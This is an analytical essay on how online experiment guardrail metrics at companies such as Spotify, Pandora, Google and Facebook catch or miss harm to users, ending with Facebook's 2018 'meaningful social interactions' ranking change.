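Spotify has a commercial interest in these figures because it sells Confidence, the testing platform it uses itself, and Rydberg's article on the 42% invites readers to start a free trial. A win rate of 12% does little to promote the platform, so a large figure for harm prevented is useful. Rydberg advises companies that need to justify their spending on experiments to add up the regressions their guardrails caught and what shipping them would have cost.

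That sum will tend to be too high. A guardrail stops a change when its estimated effect looks bad, and an estimate can look bad partly by chance. *A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer, 2022) describes the same problem with successes, called the winner's curse. When a test has little power, the results that reach significance greatly exaggerate the true effect. Significant falls in a metric are exaggerated in the same way. Rydberg also counts flat results as harmful. In his example, half of a team's features improve the product, and he treats all the others as making it worse.

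### How many changes would pass Spotify's rule

Schultzberg (2026) gives a better-documented figure in *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner*. He applied a simplified form of Spotify's launch rule, with only the conditions for success metrics and guardrails, to the latest 1,296 experiments on the company's platform. The experiments contained 1,840 comparisons between a new version and a control, and 23.1% of these met both conditions.

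Schultzberg works on the team that builds Confidence, but his paper is about statistical corrections and makes no claim about preventing harm. He applied the rule afterwards, so the 23.1% is not the share that Spotify launched. His data also include rollouts, in which a team already intends to launch and checks only the guardrails.

The paper doesn't report guardrail failures separately, but its other results set an upper limit on them. Without the correction for having several success metrics, 32.3% of comparisons would have passed, 9.2 points more than actually did. Those additional comparisons cleared every guardrail and failed only because the correction made it harder to show an improvement. At most 67.7% of comparisons can therefore have failed a guardrail, and many of those probably showed no improvement either.

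Failing a non-inferiority test is also weak evidence of harm. The median experiment had four guardrails. If those guardrails were independent, each test had 80% power, and the team hadn't applied Spotify's sample-size correction, 59% of harmless changes would fail at least one. Independence is a fair assumption, since Schultzberg found that the correlation between metrics in the same experiment was close to zero. He also reran the analysis without variance reduction, which uses data from before the test to make estimates more precise. The share that passed fell to 21.5%, even though the changes and the users were the same.

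Testing for a significant fall instead doesn't remove the problem. PostHog calculates that if a company compares a product with itself on ten guardrails, each at the 5% level, it will get at least one false alert about 40% of the time. Schultzberg says that, for this reason, a decision to abort an experiment needs a correction across all metrics. A high rate of alarms can therefore come from harmful changes or from many uncorrected tests.

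### Failed experiments elsewhere

Other companies' published figures are mostly success rates. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer collected several, where success means that the company believes a change truly improved its overall evaluation criterion:

| Company | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Microsoft | 33% |
| Bing | 15% |
| Booking.com, Google Ads, Netflix | 10% |
| Airbnb search | 8% |

Most of the underlying sources date from 2007 to 2020, and the Microsoft and Bing figures come from papers Kohavi co-wrote while working at Microsoft. He and his co-authors warn that companies count differently and offer the numbers only as rough estimates. Spotify's 12% is in the same range.

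A success rate of 10% doesn't mean that guardrails stopped the other 90%. Rydberg reports that about a third of well-designed experiments at Microsoft are positive, a third flat and a third negative. The flat third gave no reason to launch. If "negative" means that a change lowered the metric it was supposed to raise, that metric was enough to reject the negative third too. Schultzberg cites a 2022 analysis by Berman and Van den Bulte, which estimated that about 70% of nearly 5,000 effects from Optimizely, a commercial testing platform, were truly zero.

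The most useful figure would be the share of experiments in which the primary metric improved but a guardrail still stopped the launch. We can't calculate it from the success rates above. The 9% figure for Spotify is an attempt to estimate it, but it relies on Spotify's least careful description of its own number.

Even that share would include mistakes. Kohavi and colleagues calculate that if one idea in ten really works, and tests have 80% power at the 5% level, then 22% of the significant improvements are false positives. By the same arithmetic, if one change in ten really lowers a guardrail metric, about 22% of the significant falls will be false alarms, rising to 37% if only one in twenty does.

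### Whose harm the metrics record

Stopping a harmful launch can protect the user, the company or both, depending on the metric. The metrics that companies commonly guard fall into five groups:

| What the company guards | Examples | Harm to the user | Harm to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical faults | Load time, crashes, errors | Direct: wasted time, a product that fails | Follows if users leave |
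| Revenue | Purchases, subscriptions, ad impressions | Usually none | Direct |
| Engagement | Session length, retention | Unclear | Direct, if income depends on use |
| Other teams' goals | Podcast minutes, seats booked for Airbnb Experiences | Small, unless the other product served them better | Direct for the other team |
| Signs of dissatisfaction | Support contacts, uninstalls, ratings, surveys | Partly recorded | Early warning of lost customers |

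Few companies publish their full list of guardrail metrics. PostHog names some used at well-known firms, most of them commercial or technical. eBay's are purchases, items bought and the value of merchandise bought. Netflix's include engagement, retention and conversion. Airbnb's are revenue, page load speed, the share of visitors who leave at once, and seats booked for Experiences, the activities it sells.

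Spotify's mandatory guardrails for every experiment include app stability and core engagement, according to Rydberg. *Better Experiments with LLM Evals* gives session length, crash rates and retention as examples of what the rollbacks protect. A crash clearly harms the user, if only briefly. A shorter session may mean that the user became frustrated, or that they found their song sooner.

A company's revenue can conflict with its users' interests. If a website removes a misleading advertisement, its visitors are better off but its income falls, so a revenue guardrail registers the change as harm. Limits on lost engagement have sometimes blocked changes meant to protect users.

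The signs of dissatisfaction come closest to what a wellbeing floor would need. Spotify gives one example that asks users directly, a monthly survey of how good they find the search function, as part of a hypothetical test of search results. In that test, the new version gets more clicks on the first result, but people start 0.8% fewer streams from search, and the fall in streams raises the alarm rather than the survey. The survey would also measure only opinions of the search function, which users can rate highly even if the app is doing them no good.

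Companies that follow published advice on choosing guardrails are unlikely to add wellbeing on their own. Mixpanel's *Guardrail metrics*, another vendor's guide, tells readers to choose metrics that matter for product and business performance. PostHog suggests making official guardrails of the secondary metrics that have stopped experiments in the past, but wellbeing can't have stopped an experiment at a company that has never measured it. Spotify's *What is an Auto-Rollback?* acknowledges that an automatic system doesn't catch regressions in metrics that a team forgot to monitor.

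### The house rules at checkout

One frequently cited case seems to show a guardrail protecting users from a profitable change. PostHog reports that a team at Airbnb tested a checkout page that left out hosts' house rules for guests. Bookings rose, but review ratings, a guardrail metric, fell.

Airbnb described this as something that could happen. Mixpanel quotes the company as saying that if checkout doesn't display the rules, "we might see an increase in bookings but lower ratings", an example of how one team's goals can conflict with another's. PostHog presents it as a real test but gives no date, sample size or measured effect, so it is probably a hypothetical that was later retold as an event.

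The mechanism is still plausible. A guest books a flat, finds out afterwards that the host doesn't allow dogs, and leaves a poor rating. A guardrail would work well here because the guest notices the problem within a single stay, knows what caused it, and has an obvious place to complain. Airbnb also benefits from preventing the problem, since poor ratings put off future guests. The example shows what a guardrail can do when the user's and the company's interests coincide, but it doesn't show how often that happens.

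Rydberg describes some patterns that Spotify sees repeatedly, and two of them could involve harm to users. In one, people spend more time on the feature a team is promoting and less elsewhere, and their overall satisfaction falls. In the other, a change helps the average user but makes things worse for a particular group. He doesn't say how many of the rollbacks fit either pattern, or describe an actual experiment that did.

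### What data would settle the question

None of these rates shows how many stopped launches would have damaged users' wellbeing, or how many damaging ones went ahead. Suppose two companies each test 1,000 changes, 50 of which would lower wellbeing, and each stops 200.

| | Company 1 | Company 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes stopped | 200 | 200 |
| Stopped changes that would have lowered wellbeing | 10 | 40 |
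| Launched changes that lowered wellbeing | 40 | 10 |

Company 1's guardrails are unrelated to wellbeing, so they stop the same share of harmful changes as of all changes, one fifth. Company 2's guardrails stop four in five harmful changes. Yet both companies can truthfully report that guardrails stop 20% of launches. Even at company 2, 160 of the 200 stops did nothing for wellbeing.

A company could start by publishing, for each experiment, whether the primary metric improved, which guardrail failed and by how much, what the reviewers decided, and why. Some firms already record much of this. *AgentX* describes a system at Kuaishou that stores past experiments with the group of users affected, the movement in each metric, the launch decision and a later diagnosis. Totals from such records would show how many launches guardrails stopped, how many ideas didn't work, and how often the guardrail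 failure was a crash rather than a loss of revenue.

The company would also have to measure wellbeing in a random sample of experiments, regardless of their guardrail results. If it surveyed users only in experiments that failed a guardrail, it would miss any harm in those that passed. It could survey the treatment and control groups some weeks after stopping a change. If it launched the change, it could withhold it from a random group of users for several months, called a holdout, and compare them with everyone else.

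A wellbeing survey is probably too noisy to measure the effect of any single experiment reliably, but averaging over many experiments reduces the noise. If each experiment estimates the effect on wellbeing with a standard error of half a point, the average over 100 experiments has a standard error of a twentieth of a point. The company could compare the average effect of the changes it stopped with that of the changes it launched. If the stopped changes were clearly worse for people, the guardrails were giving some protection, even though nobody had designed them to. The guardrail results and the survey answers should come from different users, because a treatment group that happened to contain more unhappy people might do badly on both and create a false link between them.

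This could still miss a single change that seriously harms a few people, because an average can hide it. Users have also usually seen a stopped change for only a few weeks, so the company could learn about its slower effects only by continuing to show people a version it already suspected of hurting them.

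## Which harms to users do guardrails miss?

Most online experiments run for two weeks or less, according to data from 13 organizations cited in *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026). The paper came out of a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. The experts agreed that platforms care most about results over a quarter or a year but can't run ordinary tests for that long. Companies therefore measure the first days or weeks and extrapolate. Guardrail metrics have the same limit, so a change can pass all of them and still harm users later.

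### Harm that takes months to appear

Pandora, an American internet radio service, ran an unusually long experiment from June 2014 to April 2016 to test how many ads listeners would tolerate. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024; first circulated in 2018) describes the experiment. Pandora randomly assigned nine groups, each with 1% of its listeners, to different ad schedules and kept another 10% on the usual one. The nine schedules had three, four or six breaks an hour, with either one ad per break, two ads per break, or breaks that alternated between one and two. Almost 35 million people took part, and each stayed on the same schedule for up to 21 months.

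The differences were smaller than planned, because Pandora sometimes had no suitable ad to play and changed the schedule only in its mobile app.

| Group | Ads heard per hour | Listening hours in the final month (control = 100) | Days of listening in the final month (control = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest ads | 2.7 | 101.8 | 101.7 |
| Control | 3.6 | 100 | 100 |
| Most ads | 5.0 | 97.1 | 97.4 |

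These gaps widened for 12 to 15 months before levelling off. A 1% increase in ads lowered listening hours by about 0.02% at the start and 0.07% by the end. The most heavily exposed group heard 38% more ads than the control group. At the initial rate, that would have lowered listening hours by about 0.8%, which is within a 1% margin, but the loss in the final month was 2.9%.

Most of the decline in listening came from people using Pandora on fewer days or not at all. Only 18% came from shorter listening on the days they used it. More ads also led more people to buy the ad-free subscription, so a team that tracked only subscriptions would have counted some users' annoyance with the ads as success.

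Google found a similar delay in search advertising. People who keep seeing poor ads learn to ignore them, which is known as ads blindness. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company shows more ads and clicks rise by 5% in the first weeks. Over the next three months, users become 8% less likely to click on any given ad. Total clicks are then 3.4% below their original level (1.05 × 0.92 = 0.966).

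Simply running the test for longer doesn't isolate this learning. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), who worked in Google's search ads group, explain why in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*. The immediate effect of extra ads also varies with the season and with other updates to the system, and even small variations can swamp the slower change in behaviour. Google used two designs to get around this:

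- After the treatment ends, Google shows both groups the same ads. If the groups still behave differently, the cause is what people learned earlier. The drawback is that this gives no results until the treatment is over.
- During the treatment, Google adds a second group that gets the new ads for one day only, and draws new members for it every day. On any given day the two groups see the same ads, but one has been seeing them for months and the other is new to them.

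*Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) reports studies that usually lasted about three months each. For each of ten changes to the number or ranking of ads, users' willingness to click moved toward a new level along a roughly exponential curve. The paper attributes this mainly to the quality of the ads people had already seen or clicked. Google then cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, and Hohnhold and colleagues report that this benefited both users and the business.

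An exponential curve makes it possible to estimate how much a short test misses. Participants in the 2026 workshop said that a change in ranking on social media can take about a month to reach half of its long-run effect on daily users. If the effect starts at zero and follows the same kind of curve, the share of it that has appeared after t months is

1 − 2^(−t)

The effect takes about 100 days to reach 90% of its full size. After two weeks it has reached 28%, but its average over those two weeks is only about 15%. A change that will eventually reduce daily users by 2% therefore shows an average fall of 0.3% during a two-week test.

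### When the early result points the wrong way

Facebook once tested sending people only a few notifications that they were likely to rate highly. Visits fell at first, but the data scientists kept the test going for a year because they expected happier users to come back more. Visits slowly recovered and then rose above the control group's. Users were also more satisfied, according to the data scientists' account quoted in *Analytics at Meta* (2023).

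Now suppose that Facebook had started with few notifications and a team had proposed sending many. Visits would have risen in the first weeks, and the change would have passed any guardrail on engagement. A year later, people would have been less satisfied and visited less often, but by then the test would have been over. (Meta, which owns Facebook, has since reported fewer notifications on Instagram too. In *A New Ranking Framework for Better Notification Quality on Instagram* (2025), it says a new system cut their daily number and raised the share that people click. That share tends to rise whenever a company drops its weakest notifications, so it is poor evidence that users are better off.)

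Sigerson and colleagues list other reversals, including these:

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removes some quality terms from its ranking, including those against clickbait | After one month, posts shown rise by about 0.4% | After two years, users are less active |
| YouTube ranks "trashy" or tabloid-style videos lower | After three weeks, watch time falls by 0.5% | After three months, watch time is higher than in the comparison group |
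| Bing deliberately makes its search results less relevant | Users put more effort into each search | Users gradually return less often |

Facebook's change is the most worrying of the three for a guardrail on activity, because its early result looked like an improvement.

Most workshop participants didn't think reversals were common, and believed published work overstates them because reversals make better stories. In 95% of 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months. Microsoft could not find one experiment in which a significant result in one direction later became significant in the other.

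This is good evidence that early results usually have the right sign, but a guardrail can fail even when the effect never changes sign. Pandora's extra ads reduced listening from the start, and the loss grew from less than 1% to almost 3%. Two months would have been too short to see most of that loss. Platforms usually end clearly harmful tests early, so they know less about how losses develop than about how gains do. The record also covers only visits, viewing and revenue, so we can't tell from it whether wellbeing follows the same pattern.

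### What holdouts can and cannot do

Companies usually address delayed harm by keeping a holdout group of users on the old version. Collis explains in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* that Facebook has kept a holdout group away from all the changes under test so that it can measure their combined effect over a long period. Some companies also use holdouts to set team goals. In *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) describe goals that run for six to 12 months and are measured by comparing users who received a team's new features with users who didn't.

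To run a holdout, engineers have to maintain the old version of the product, and if the new one is better, the people in the holdout go without it. Platforms therefore tend to reserve holdouts for their most important changes. A holdout that covers many launches is also hard to interpret, because the product keeps changing during the comparison. The company may learn that a year of launches has left users worse off without learning which launch was responsible.

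A quicker approach is to predict the long-run effect from early measurements. The prediction is called a surrogate, and Google built one for ads from its three-month studies. Surrogates work best for changes similar to those used to build them. One workshop participant gave an example of how they can fail. Suppose past experiments show that people who return after seven days tend to stay for good. A team could then send everyone a notification every seven days, which would raise the number who return after seven days without making anyone more likely to stay.

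To build a surrogate for wellbeing, a company would need long experiments that measured wellbeing. Ordinary records of who was happy and who stayed could mislead it because, for example, people with more free time may use a product more both now and later. Goli and colleagues tried several methods on non-experimental data from Pandora, and some got the direction of the effect wrong.

### Harm to a small group

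Suppose a change lowers some measure by 20% for 1% of users and leaves everyone else alone. The average falls by only

0.01 × 20% = 0.2%

and the change passes a guardrail with a 1% margin. Those users could lose 90% and the average would still be within the margin.

Platforms disagree about how often effects are this uneven. Several told Cunningham and colleagues that they often see large differences by country, age or frequency of use, while others found that most ranking changes affect groups in similar proportions. One possible example of an uneven effect is a feed full of dieting videos, which could be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder even though most people can watch such videos without harm.

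The remedy is to test the guardrail separately in each group that might be affected. If a group makes up 1% of users, a test big enough to rule out a 1% fall across all users can also rule out a 10% fall within the group, provided the measure varies about as much inside the group as outside. The group has only a hundredth of the users, but a margin ten times as wide needs only a hundredth as many people. Ruling out a 1% fall within the group would take 100 times as many users in total, but a 10% margin is narrow enough to catch a 20% loss. Averaged over all users, that loss is a fall of only 0.2%, and ruling that out would take 25 times as many users as the original test.

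A company that doesn't know which group to check needs more users in its experiment, because each group adds another guardrail. With 20 groups, Spotify's correction would require 99% power in each test, which takes about 2.6 times as many users as 80% power.

A company also can't test some groups because it has no record of who belongs to them. A platform knows which country people are in and how often they visit, but it usually doesn't know who has an eating disorder, and many users wouldn't want it to. One solution is to define the group by what people see. Cunningham and colleagues cite a proposed change to YouTube's recommender that aimed to reduce "unhealthy" viewing among the 5% of users most exposed to it. This protects people who watch a lot of such videos, but it would miss someone harmed by only a few.

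Guardrails can also miss harm to people who visit rarely. Short experiments include too many heavy users, because someone who doesn't open the app during the test never enters it. A two-week test can measure harm to someone who visits once a month only if they visit during those two weeks.

A company could also count how many people fall below a low score on a wellbeing survey, without knowing in advance who they are. Suppose scores follow a normal distribution and 5% of users are below the line. If a change lowers the scores of a random 1% of users by two standard deviations, the share below the line rises to about 5.6%. Detecting that rise with 80% power takes about 23,000 answers in each group, compared with about 39,000 to detect the fall in the average. The difference is useful but not dramatic, because many of the people harmed started with good scores and remain above the line. The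 count is also closer to what most people would want from a wellbeing floor, since a floor on the average alone would offer little protection.

### Small losses that add up

A guardrail with a 1% margin will usually pass a change that lowers a metric by 0.2%. If a company launches fifty such changes, the metric ends up at

0.998^50 ≈ 0.905

of its original value, a loss of about 9.5%. Large platforms run so many experiments that fifty small losses are easy to accumulate even if most launches do no damage.

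The company could try to prevent this with narrower margins. To lose no more than 1% over fifty launches, it could allow each one a loss of only about 0.02%. That margin is a fiftieth of the original one, so each test would need 2,500 times as many users, which is more than any company has.

The fifty changes are far easier to measure together. A holdout group that has received none of them would differ from everyone else by about 9.5%, which takes very few users to detect. This is a strong reason to keep a holdout, even for a company that trusts its guardrails. The company also has to decide in advance what it will do if the holdout is better off. By the time it finds out, it may have built other features on the harmful ones, and each of the fifty changes will have passed its own test.

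### Versions that pass by luck

Repeated attempts make accumulated losses worse. If a change fails a guardrail, the team can adjust it slightly and try again. Suppose it tests ten versions separately, and each lowers the metric by exactly the margin and so has a 5% chance of passing. The chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40%

The team may sincerely believe that each revision fixed the problem, and the version that passes seems to confirm it. Alcain and colleagues call this the "Safe" winner's curse and warn that it can degrade a metric over time.

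When a company launches versions that tested well partly by luck, its records also understate its losses. Suppose a team tests five versions of a feature, each of which truly lowers a guardrail metric by 0.4%, and each test has a standard error of 0.3%. If the team launches the version with the best guardrail result, that result will on average be about −0.05%. After fifty such launches, the estimated losses add up to about 2.5%, while the real loss is 18%.

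Testing the chosen version again on new users would remove this bias, because its earlier luck wouldn't carry over. Alcain and colleagues suggest a statistical correction called shrinkage, which pulls each estimate toward the average effect of past changes:

corrected estimate = B × estimate + (1 − B) × past average

Here B = v / (v + s²), where v is the variance of the true effects of past changes and s is the standard error of the new test. A noisy test has a low B, so the correction gives more weight to past changes. If similar changes have lowered the metric by 0.4% on average, with a standard deviation of 0.15%, then B is 0.2 and the lucky estimate of −0.05% becomes −0.33%, which is close to the true effect.

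The correction depends on an accurate record of past changes. If a company estimates the past average from launched changes alone, and does not adjust for lucky results, the average will be too close to zero and shrinkage will make harmful changes look safer. Alcain and colleagues acknowledge that their correction also requires much stronger evidence before it blocks a harmful launch. They favour a more elaborate version that barely changes extreme results, so a very large fall would still block a launch.

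### Harm outside the treatment group

An A/B test compares two groups of users, but a change can also affect advertisers, publishers and the users' friends. Hohnhold and colleagues list this among the limitations of testing at Google. An experiment that randomizes users is not suited to measuring how a change affects advertisers and publishers, or how they react.

News publishers react strongly to ranking changes, but usually not while a change is being tested on a small share of users. Suppose a new ranking gives angry headlines 30% more views. If the test covers 1% of users, a publisher that writes angrier headlines gains only 0.3% more views overall, which it probably won't notice. After a full launch it gains 30% and has good reason to change what it writes, as publishers did after Facebook changed its ranking in 2018. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between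 2021-2024* (2025) gives this kind of adaptation as one reason to study years of data instead of short periods around a change. Another reason is that ranking affects how people behave on the platform, and the algorithm then learns from that behaviour.

Even if publishers did react during the test, their new headlines would reach both groups, so most of the harm wouldn't show up in the difference between them, just as the effects of holidays and news don't. A holdout doesn't solve this problem, because people in it keep the old ranking but read articles by publishers who now write for the new one.

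An experiment can also miss effects that reach users through their friends. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) summarizes an experiment that gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed and found no significant effect on political polarization. One possible reason is that the participants' friends still had the ordinary ranked feed, which continued to influence what those friends shared. Changing everyone's feed might have had a different effect.

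A company can measure these effects by randomizing whole regions instead of individuals, so that most of a local publisher's readers and most of a person's friends get the same version. This makes the estimates less precise. Goli and colleagues note that regional tests in traditional media had little statistical power because there were so few areas to compare, and a platform with a billion users may have only a few hundred usable regions. National publishers would also still have readers in both groups.

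### Harm that usage does not record

The previous failures would occur even with a perfect measure of wellbeing. In practice, companies mostly set guardrails on usage, and people may use a product that makes them less happy. The best evidence for this comes from experiments in which researchers pay people to stop using a product.

In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2019), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues report an experiment on deactivating Facebook. They recruited 2,743 American users through ads that didn't mention the study's purpose and asked each how much money they would need to deactivate their account for four weeks. About 61% named less than $102. The researchers randomly chose some of these people, paid them $102 to deactivate for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections, and compared them with the rest. Over 90% of those assigned to deactivate complied, and over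 98% of participants completed the final survey.

Deactivating Facebook freed about an hour a day. People spent more time with friends and family and more time watching television alone, but less time on other social media. An index of wellbeing that included happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety improved by 0.09 standard deviations. This is small, but Allcott and colleagues estimate that it is 25–40% of the effect of psychological interventions such as self-help, group training and individual therapy. Several weeks later, the people who had deactivated used the Facebook app about 22% less than the control group, and about 80% of them agreed that the break had been good for them.

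On an engagement guardrail, deactivation would count as the worst possible result because usage falls to zero, and a feature that brought people back for another hour a day would count as an improvement.

The participants still valued Facebook highly. With the sample weighted to match Facebook's American users, the typical user wanted $100 to give it up for four weeks. People who had deactivated still wanted to be paid to stay away for another four weeks, but they asked for up to 14% less, which suggests they had learned something about life without it. They also knew less about the news than people who had stayed on Facebook. Facebook produces large benefits if people's choices are the better guide to what is good for them, but does slight harm if their survey answers are. Allcott and colleagues leave open which is the better guide. Anyone setting a wellbeing floor would have to choose,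 because the two measures lead to different conclusions about whether people need protection.

The result has other limits. Allcott and colleagues studied people who used Facebook for more than 15 minutes a day and were willing to leave for $102. Participants reported their own wellbeing and knew whether they had deactivated, though the researchers found no sign that people gave the answers they thought were wanted. The improvement in brief text-message surveys during the four weeks was not statistically significant. The study took place in the weeks before an election, when Facebook may be unusually unpleasant. Leaving while your friends remain is also a different experience from leaving together as a group.

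In a later and much larger experiment, Meta and outside researchers, led by Allcott and Matthew Gentzkow, studied deactivation among 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users for the six weeks before the 2020 election. Meta drew the sample from its own list of users, so the study didn't depend on who clicked an ad. The 2024 paper that Iyer summarizes is about political knowledge, beliefs and voting rather than wellbeing, but it shows that a platform can run this kind of test on tens of thousands of people.

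A fall in usage doesn't prove that wellbeing has improved either. In the experiment with a time-ordered feed, people spent less time on Facebook and Instagram but more on TikTok and YouTube. A platform's own records show that someone has left, but not whether they then see a friend or watch videos elsewhere.

A single product change has too small an effect for a wellbeing survey to work as a guardrail. Suppose an hour a day on Facebook lowers wellbeing by 0.09 standard deviations, and the effect is proportional to time spent. A feature that adds one minute a day would then lower wellbeing by 0.0015 standard deviations. Detecting that with 80% power would take about seven million survey answers in each group. The proportional rule is crude, since some minutes are surely worse than others, but even big changes have small effects. Cunningham and colleagues report that changes to ranking typically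 move broad measures such as wellbeing by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months.

Questions about specific experiences work better than questions about general wellbeing. When Instagram hid like counts, reports of negative comparison with other people fell by 2%, but general wellbeing did not measurably change. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that it is possible to reduce teenagers' unwanted contact from strangers but quite difficult to raise their general wellbeing. A guardrail on a specific bad experience is therefore practical, as long as the company already knows which experience to ask about.

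To look for harms that nobody thought to ask about, a company could run a deactivation experiment on the whole product every year or two. This would compare users with non-users, which an ordinary A/B test doesn't do. Detecting an effect of 0.09 standard deviations takes about 1,900 people in each group, so paying one group $102 each to stay off the product would cost about $200,000.

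## What happened when Facebook maximized meaningful social interactions?

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, told product teams to shift their focus from finding people relevant content to helping them interact more with friends and family. The company began ranking its News Feed, the personalized list of posts people see when they open the app, to raise a weighted count of comments, reshares and similar acts, which it called meaningful social interactions (MSI). Most of what outsiders know about the results comes from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, disclosed in 2021.

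### Two reasons for the change

Facebook gave its public reason a month earlier. In *Hard Questions*, Ginsberg and Burke (2017), Facebook's director of research and one of its research scientists, reviewed research on social media and wellbeing. They concluded that the effect depends on how people use social media. In one experiment, University of Michigan students who read Facebook for ten minutes were in a worse mood at the end of the day than students who posted or talked to friends on it. Burke's own work with Carnegie Mellon University found that people who exchanged more messages and comments reported improvements in loneliness, depression and social support, especially when they talked with close friends. People in that study chose how active to be, so it is weaker evidence of cause than the Michigan experiment.

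The research supported a fairly narrow kind of contact. Ginsberg and Burke wrote that people had to interact one-on-one and that broadcasting status updates wasn't enough. They also cited a study in which people who liked twice as many posts as average reported worse mental health.

Zuckerberg presented the change as a sacrifice, since he expected people to spend less time on Facebook. But the company also had a commercial reason, according to *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a *Wall Street Journal* article by Hagey and Horwitz that drew on internal memos and training videos. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017. People had been writing fewer original posts for years, and nothing the company tried had stopped the decline. Staff feared that users might eventually leave. They never worked out exactly why the numbers were falling, but they suspected that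 professional video was crowding out posts by ordinary people.

One employee said in a training video that Facebook had an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies with too much video, and that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them. On this view, the ethical and business reasons supported each other, and in early 2018 both favored getting friends to comment on each other's posts again. The two reasons would conflict if comments kept people active but made them miserable.

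### How the points worked

Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a CNN report on the documents, gives the scale that Facebook adopted for the first half of 2018:

| Act | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| RSVP to an event | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

(Hagey and Horwitz put some RSVPs at 30 points, but otherwise the two reports agree.) Facebook then multiplied the points by a number based on how close the two people were. The multiplier was 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

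A comment was "significant" if it had at least five different tokens (roughly, words). Messages and reshares could also qualify by including a photo or video. "You are a complete idiot" therefore earned the full 30 points, but "So happy for you" did not, because it has only four words.

The feed has to put posts in order before anyone has responded to them, so the software predicts the responses. Mosseri (2018), in *Bringing People Closer Together*, described this when he was head of News Feed: Facebook would predict which posts people might want to discuss with their friends and show those higher up. In simplified form, a post's score for a particular user is

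expected MSI = closeness × sum of (points for each act × probability of that act)

The real score had many other components. Facebook has said that its software can use more than 10,000 signals to make these predictions, and some factors lower a post's score.

The team adopted MSI as its goal in November 2017. It had "a little over one month" to decide how much a comment should count compared with a like, according to an internal note of 21 December that Metz quotes. It surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful. People cared more about who was responding than about the type of response. Many put a low value on having their posts reshared, because the conversation that followed was between the sharer and the sharer's friends, but a reshare with a few words added still earned 30 points.

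The team also used experiments in which some posts had received a few extra likes or comments. It used the results to predict how many more original posts people would write if they got more of each kind of feedback. This was a sensible way to find out what keeps people posting, which was the commercial problem, but it doesn't show what makes them happier. Metz doesn't mention anyone checking the finished score against wellbeing.

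Jenna Burrell, a researcher at the nonprofit Data & Society, told Metz that the survey work looked quite limited because it didn't cover the content of posts and comments. A Facebook spokeswoman replied that MSI drew on a good deal of internal and external research, and that the company tested three strengths of it on some users before launch. She also said MSI wasn't a "sea change", since Facebook already used likes, comments and shares in its ranking.

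### A kind message and a quarrel

Suppose Ana tells her friends that she has finished her cancer treatment. On the same day, a newspaper posts an article about a local school on its page, and strangers argue in the comments. The numbers below are invented, and the table assumes that interactions between friends count in full.

| | Ana's news | The quarrel |
|---|---|---|
| Likes | 60 × 1 = 60 | 10 × 1 = 10 |
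| Reactions | 20 "love" × 5 = 100 | 30 "angry" × 5 = 150 |
| Significant comments | 8 × 30 = 240 | 60 × 30 = 1,800 |
| Total before closeness | 400 | 1,960 |
| Closeness | × 1 | × 0.3 |
| MSI | 400 | 588 |

The quarrel outscores Ana's post even though Facebook discounts interactions between strangers by 70%. People who are pleased for Ana comment once, but people in an argument keep replying, so six angry readers could write all 60 comments. Each of those comments is worth 9 points after the discount, as much as nine likes from Ana's friends.

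If Facebook had set the multiplier for strangers at 0.2, Ana's news would have come out just ahead, 400 to 392. The weights therefore mattered a lot, but changing them could not have fixed the underlying problem. The formula measures how much people write and how well they know each other, but not whether they are being kind.

Facebook later tried to add one. In *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin list an internal note on removing engagement bait (posts that goad people into responding), bullying and excessive comments from the metric. Mosseri had promised in 2018 that Facebook would keep demoting engagement bait posts, but the note suggests responses to them were still counting toward MSI.

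### What improved and what got worse

By the company's own measures, the change mostly worked. Tests in August 2018 showed that it had slowed the fall in comments and, in most cases, raised the number of people using Facebook each day. According to an internal memo, posts shared by close contacts were also more trustworthy and more meaningful to users than posts from distant acquaintances. This is the benefit one would expect from Ginsberg and Burke's review.

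It is less clear whether the change reduced the time people spent on Facebook. Hagey and Horwitz report that time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted. Metz cites a November 2019 research note according to which MSI increased both revenue and the time people spent looking at their feeds. Both could be true if people spent more time in the feed and less elsewhere on Facebook. Fortune (2018) reported a fall of roughly 5% in total time at the end of January 2018, but most of that fall probably had other causes, because Facebook had announced the change less than three weeks earlier and it was due to take months.

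MSI also did worse in some countries. In April 2018 Facebook found that MSI was reducing the number of daily Android users in India. The proposed remedy was to rely less on MSI and recommend more video, and by the end of September the company had identified 11 countries for a mixture of the two. The change to MSI was supposed to reduce passive video, but Facebook was willing to bring the video back within months when MSI reduced the number of users.

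During the summer of 2018, Facebook's data scientists repeatedly surveyed users and found that many thought the quality of their feeds had declined. Hagey and Horwitz don't say how large the decline was, but they report that the harm from rewarding comments and reshares outweighed the benefits of showing more posts from close contacts.

Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that autumn that the ranking favoured divisive material. He cited a BuzzFeed post called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which drew 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. BuzzFeed's articles on self-care and animals reached few people. He wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

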